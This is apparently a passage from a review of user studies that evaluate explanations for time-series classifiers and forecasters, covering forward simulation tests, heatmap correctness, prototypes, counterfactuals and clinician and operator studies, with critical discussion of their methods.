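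A test of whether people can spot a model's errors needs to measure how often they reject wrong outputs and how often they accept correct ones, because someone who rejects every output catches every mistake. A test of whether explanations improve decisions needs a comparison group that sees the model's output without an explanation. If cardiologists are right 80% of the time alone, 88% with the network's score, and 88% with the score and a saliency map, the score has improved their accuracy but adding the map hasn't improved it further.

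Success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. Suppose a network classifies recordings as "faulty" when they contain a burst produced by the test-bench sensor. Engineers who notice this pattern can predict the network's outputs almost perfectly, whether or not they know where the burst comes from. But those who mistake the burst for a symptom of a fault will not recognise the network's errors.

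### Forward simulation

The usual human-grounded test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. They normally begin with a training phase, where they see examples with the model's decisions. In the test phase, the researchers hide the decisions and count how many the participants predict correctly.

The explanation must not give participants the answer. In Ghods and Cook's study, the similarity scores above the pictures gave it away. A saliency map is safer if it shows only which parts of the series the model used, since participants still have to work out what those parts mean.

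Forward simulation also does not cleanly separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the world. If a classifier distinguishes winter from summer with 98% accuracy, a person who can do the same will predict about 98% of its outputs without knowing how it works. The test is most informative when participants can predict the output only from what they know about the model.

### Heatmaps of known correctness

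*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward simulation test designed to find out how faithful an explanation has to be before it helps people. Earlier studies with images had found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's performance, possibly because participants could recognise the objects regardless of the explanation.

Each curve in the experiment had 200 time steps and combined a random walk, which drifts up and down by chance, with a peak or valley 30 steps wide at a random position. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random walk produced bumps of similar size, so participants could not easily tell by eye which one had been added.

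A heatmap showed participants where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley. Baer and colleagues added noise to make it resemble a real attribution. For the less correct versions, they shifted the highlighted region sideways by about 5, 9 or 14 time steps, leaving 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapping the feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

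| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% correct and fully correct heatmaps was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a loss of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20 curves, would matter. The measured loss was 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The data are therefore consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost three curves in 20, so they don't show that an 85% correct heatmap is good enough.

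When heatmap correctness fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy dropped by only 0.019, and the researchers could rule out a drop as large as 0.10. They take the overall pattern as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But the curve may flatten simply because accuracy at 70% was already only 0.044 above guessing, so it could hardly fall by another 0.10 unless the heatmaps misled people. The result shows that a 70% correct heatmap was nearly useless in this task, but it is weak evidence for a threshold.

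The averages also obscure a split among the participants who saw fully correct heatmaps. Twenty-three of these 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 right, so the 23 had learned something. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The spread in accuracy in the 55% group was also close to the 0.11 expected from guessing.

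It is less clear what the successful participants had learned. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of the 23 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. The nine may have been unable to put a correct idea into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them reached an accuracy of 0.8. About 12% of all participants described only the highlighted areas, not the curve, so some of them may not have understood how to use a heatmap.

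People judged their own understanding poorly. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed, although that group as a whole did little better than guessing. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the group with fully correct heatmaps (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly negligibly in the others. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed most of the harm caused by the wrong heatmaps.

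The experiment used a simulated classifier that followed one simple rule and never made a mistake, so it could not test whether people notice a classifier's errors. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than no heatmap. Real attributions also fail in other ways, such as by scattering over the whole series. Nobody knows where existing methods would fall on this scale of correctness.

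### Prototypes, counterfactuals and interaction

Adding more kinds of explanation does not necessarily help users. In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues ran a forward simulation test in Bergen with 65 volunteers, all students or researchers in informatics. One group studied six prototypes, three from each class. The second also saw a counterfactual for each prototype, made with Native Guide, which copies part of a series from the other class. The third could also change individual points of a prototype and see how the classifier's decision, its confidence and the counterfactual changed.

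The researchers used three datasets, each with one series per day. The classifier labelled electricity use in Italian households as winter or summer. It labelled pedestrian counts on a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown and power demand at a car-charging station as weekday or weekend. For each dataset, participants predicted the classifier's decision for ten real series and could not look back at the prototypes.

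| What participants saw in training | Household power | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% ± 14 |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% ± 20 |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and interaction | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% ± 20 |
| *Accuracy of the classifier itself* | 98% | 96% | 57% | |

The group with the least information did best overall, but the differences are small compared with the spread, and Håvardstun and colleagues report no significance test. The order also changed between datasets, and the group with counterfactuals did best on the pedestrian data. There is no sign in the results that counterfactuals or interaction helped, but the study does not establish that they hurt.

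Håvardstun and colleagues suggest three reasons. Non-experts may be unable to use the extra information. Interaction may also have led people to give up a rough rule that usually worked, because they found cases where it failed. On the pedestrian data, for example, participants often relied on whether the curve began with a sharp dip. Finally, all three groups spent about 16 minutes on the whole task, although experimenting with a model would normally take longer than only looking at examples.

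In the car-charging dataset, the more common class made up about 74% of the data, so a program that always chose that class would have beaten the classifier, which was 57% accurate. Someone who correctly recognised every weekend would have predicted only about 57% of the classifier's outputs. On the other two datasets, the same skill would have given a nearly perfect score without any understanding of the classifier. A total score across the three datasets therefore combines tests in which knowledge of daily life affects the score very differently.

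Overall accuracy was 66.7%, which is better than guessing. But as in Baer and colleagues' experiment, every group received an explanation, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from the explanations and how much from what people already know about weekends and winters.

### Operators who predict the process

In a factory, the people using a model usually know the process well. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from paper-pulp production (*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, 2024). The model was a transformer that forecasts a key process value, so the study provides evidence about forecasting, not classification. The dashboard showed the forecast, its usual accuracy, the importance of each sensor and the sensor readings.

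To test forward simulation, the researchers covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to point to where it would go. Only two of seven operators in one process and two of six in the other used the explanations to do this. (Elsewhere, the paper reports eight and six participants.) The rest looked at the sensors they check every day and predicted where the process itself was heading.

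An operator who knows the process well could guess many of the model's hidden forecasts by predicting the process itself, without learning anything about the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones, because when a forecast is wrong, an operator who predicts the process will give a different answer from the model's.

The test was more useful for finding faults in the dashboard that no removal test would have revealed. All eight mining operators struggled to find the information they needed, and follow-up questions showed that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally rely on. The attention weights for individual sensors and time steps were mostly redundant because the display of sensor importance already contained the same information.

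The four operators who used the explanations had also shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session. The others may have relied on their usual routine because they didn't understand the sensor-importance display, so the result does not show that explanations are useless to experts.

### Physicians and wrong predictions

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether people can spot errors. Fourteen physicians thought aloud while using two interfaces for a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into four classes. One interface showed feature importance. The other showed the training heartbeats that the network treated as most similar to the one being classified, along with their classes, and let the physicians edit the input heartbeat in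 medically meaningful ways.

When the physicians were shown feature-importance explanations, they often persuaded themselves to accept wrong predictions. Some abandoned their own first assessment and searched the heartbeat for something to justify the network's answer. Critics of post-hoc explanation warn about this false sense of understanding, and here it affected people trained to read ECGs.

Seeing similar heartbeats helped physicians judge when to trust the network. If those heartbeats came from several classes, a physician could compare them to decide whether the beat being classified was inherently ambiguous or the network had failed to learn to distinguish the classes. The editor let physicians change a heartbeat and check whether the network's output changed as a doctor would expect.

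These are observations of how physicians reasoned, not counts of the errors they caught. The better interface also differed from the other in several ways, combining examples, a display of the network's uncertainty and an editor. So it is hard to tell which part helped, or whether a saliency map would have done better with an editor.

### Which explanations people prefer

Much of the other evidence is about which explanations people prefer. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 455 people recruited online and asked which was better (*How Can I Explain This to You?*, 2020). The tests covered images, text, audio and ECGs. The ECG explanations were similar examples from the training data and three kinds of highlighting (SHAP, gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM++, a relative of class activation mapping). When an ECG pair included examples, people chose them in 84.8%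 of responses. They also preferred examples for images (89.6%) and audio (70.9%), but for text they preferred highlighted words.

Most of these participants could not read an ECG. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected this, so they gave the true class in the attention-check questions. Examples may have been popular because people can see that two traces look alike without knowing what either means. This preference fits the argument that highlighting works best when people can understand the highlighted data, as they can with words. But it doesn't show that those who chose examples understood the network any better.

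People who work with ECGs have expressed a different preference. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people at Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian telemedicine company: four medical technicians, three developers and two executives. The company was developing a network that flags unreadable ECGs so technicians can repeat them before the patient leaves. All nine found saliency maps useful, and almost all thought them the best choice for technicians, partly because they contain so little information. They thought counterfactuals suited training better, since a technician could compare a faulty recording with a corrected one.

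*Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a later needs assessment in which medical professionals also preferred saliency maps to counterfactuals. They said the maps corresponded more clearly to how they read ECGs.

The professionals' answers don't directly contradict those of the online participants. The professionals compared saliency maps with counterfactuals, which are altered recordings, while the online participants compared them with real recordings from the training data. The professionals could also interpret the highlighted waves themselves. But the physicians in Suresh and colleagues' study could read ECGs too, and they still accepted wrong predictions when shown feature importance. So the format professionals ask for may not be the one that helps them most.

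### Fluent text and perceived faithfulness

People's preference for an explanation can even distort their judgement of whether it is faithful. *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025), a master's thesis, compared two ways of putting attributions into words. The attributions came from a recurrent network that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. A program wrote one version by inserting the most important sensors and time steps into fixed sentences, and a language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the other from the same kind of information.

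Twelve people, three of them familiar with explainable AI, each compared the fixed sentences with the language model's text for 12 series. They preferred the language model's text in 77.8% of responses. The nine non-experts also rated it as significantly more faithful, although the fixed sentences match the attributions by design. The three experts found the language model's text clearer and more helpful, but their faithfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Pourghasem suspects that people who find a text unclear also rate it lower on everything else.

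The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because they treat the 12 ratings from each person as independent. Even so, non-experts' greater trust in the wrong text is a concern. In earlier trials, the language model had mistaken attributions for sensor readings. It explained one prediction by a strong upward acceleration, but the large number was only the importance of that sensor. Instructing the model not to infer movements stopped this, but readers would have been unlikely to notice the mistake in such fluent text.

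Most participants preferred text with plots to text alone. Experts found the combination most helpful in 81% of responses, and non-experts in 68%. A plot at least lets the reader check the text against the attributions.

### Evidence from forecasting models

Some of the larger experiments with time series concern models that predict future values. In *TSFeatLIME*, Ma, McAreavey and Liu (2025) tested a variant of LIME on 160 people, split between treatment and control groups, by measuring how well they could predict changes in the model's output. The explanations were significantly more effective for people without a background in computer science.

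*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a small set of examples that shows how a model behaves in general. The method ranks stretches of a series by features such as a strong trend or a sudden change, then selects stretches that differ from one another. In an experiment, 103 students saw six examples of a model's stock-price forecasts and then had to pick that model's forecast out of three. Those who saw the INSIGHTS examples were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw examples chosen by an existing method, ProtoDash, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Both groups did much better than the 33% expected from guessing, but the stock model was very simple, forecasting just the previous price plus noise.

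Eini Porat and colleagues also interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that predicts heart rate. The clinicians noticed more kinds of model behaviour, such as how it handled oscillations, with the INSIGHTS examples than with random ones, which rarely gave them any insight into the model. Yet they called the model good and trustworthy whichever examples they saw. They also said they would need further information, such as a heatmap, to understand individual predictions.

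Saluja and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP greatly helped lay people understand forecasts of a consultancy's sales. The inputs were sales activities with names anyone can understand. The result may not extend to signals such as heartbeats or vibration, where single readings mean little.

### Where the studies conflict

The studies show fairly consistently that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it taught them. Their results conflict on whether interaction helps. Physicians used Suresh and colleagues' editor to test ideas about the network, while Håvardstun and colleagues' participants showed no measurable gain from changing a series and watching the result.

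The two studies may have reached different results because their participants could change different things. The physicians could make medically meaningful changes, and they already had expectations about what each one should do. The students in Bergen moved individual time points, which mean little on their own, whether in an editor or a saliency map. But part of the conflict may come from the measures, since one study observed how experts reasoned and the other counted correct predictions.

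Results on expertise are also mixed. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped people without a computing background more than those with one, whereas the few operators who used Brorsson and colleagues' explanations were those who understood them best. In Eini Porat and colleagues' experiment, graduate students gained more than undergraduates from the INSIGHTS examples. "Expert" can mean someone who knows the signal, the process or machine learning, and few experiments separate these. Baer and colleagues deliberately kept knowledge of the signal out of their experiment, so we can infer little from their results about how a cardiologist would cope with a heatmap that is 70% correct.

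### Needs that few studies have tested

Most of the experiments measure prediction or satisfaction. Hardly any studies of time-series classifiers test whether explanations help users spot errors, make better decisions or act on the result. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. Suresh and colleagues note that feature weights have generally not improved people's decisions in experiments.

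It is difficult to test whether people can spot a good classifier's errors. The heartbeat network in Suresh and colleagues' study was 98.3% accurate, so a physician would see about one mistake in every 59 beats. Researchers can show more mistakes than would normally occur, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be at work. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. Researchers could then see, for instance, whether an engineer shown an accurate map of the burst from the test bench realises that the network has learned the wrong thing.

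None of these experiments measured whether developers could find a fault in a network, or whether a patient could use an explanation to challenge a decision. These are among the main reasons people give for wanting explanations.

Lucic and colleagues planned a trial that would address several of the unmet needs. Six clinics would each work under two of three conditions, switching halfway through. The conditions were no AI, the network's warning alone, and the warning with a saliency map. Technicians would record whether they agreed with each warning and whether they repeated the ECG. Doctors would then judge which recordings had really been unreadable.

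The trial would be a real test of the technicians' judgement, because the network made many mistakes. About 7.5% of the company's examinations are of low quality. At the precision and recall that Lucic and colleagues report, the network would flag about 46 of every 1,000 ECGs, about 15 of them wrongly, and would miss more than 40 low-quality ones. A useful saliency map would help technicians dismiss the false alarms and fix the problem in the other flagged ECGs before the patient went home. The 2022 paper gives the trial's design but no results, so its evidence for saliency maps is the opinion of the nine people interviewed.
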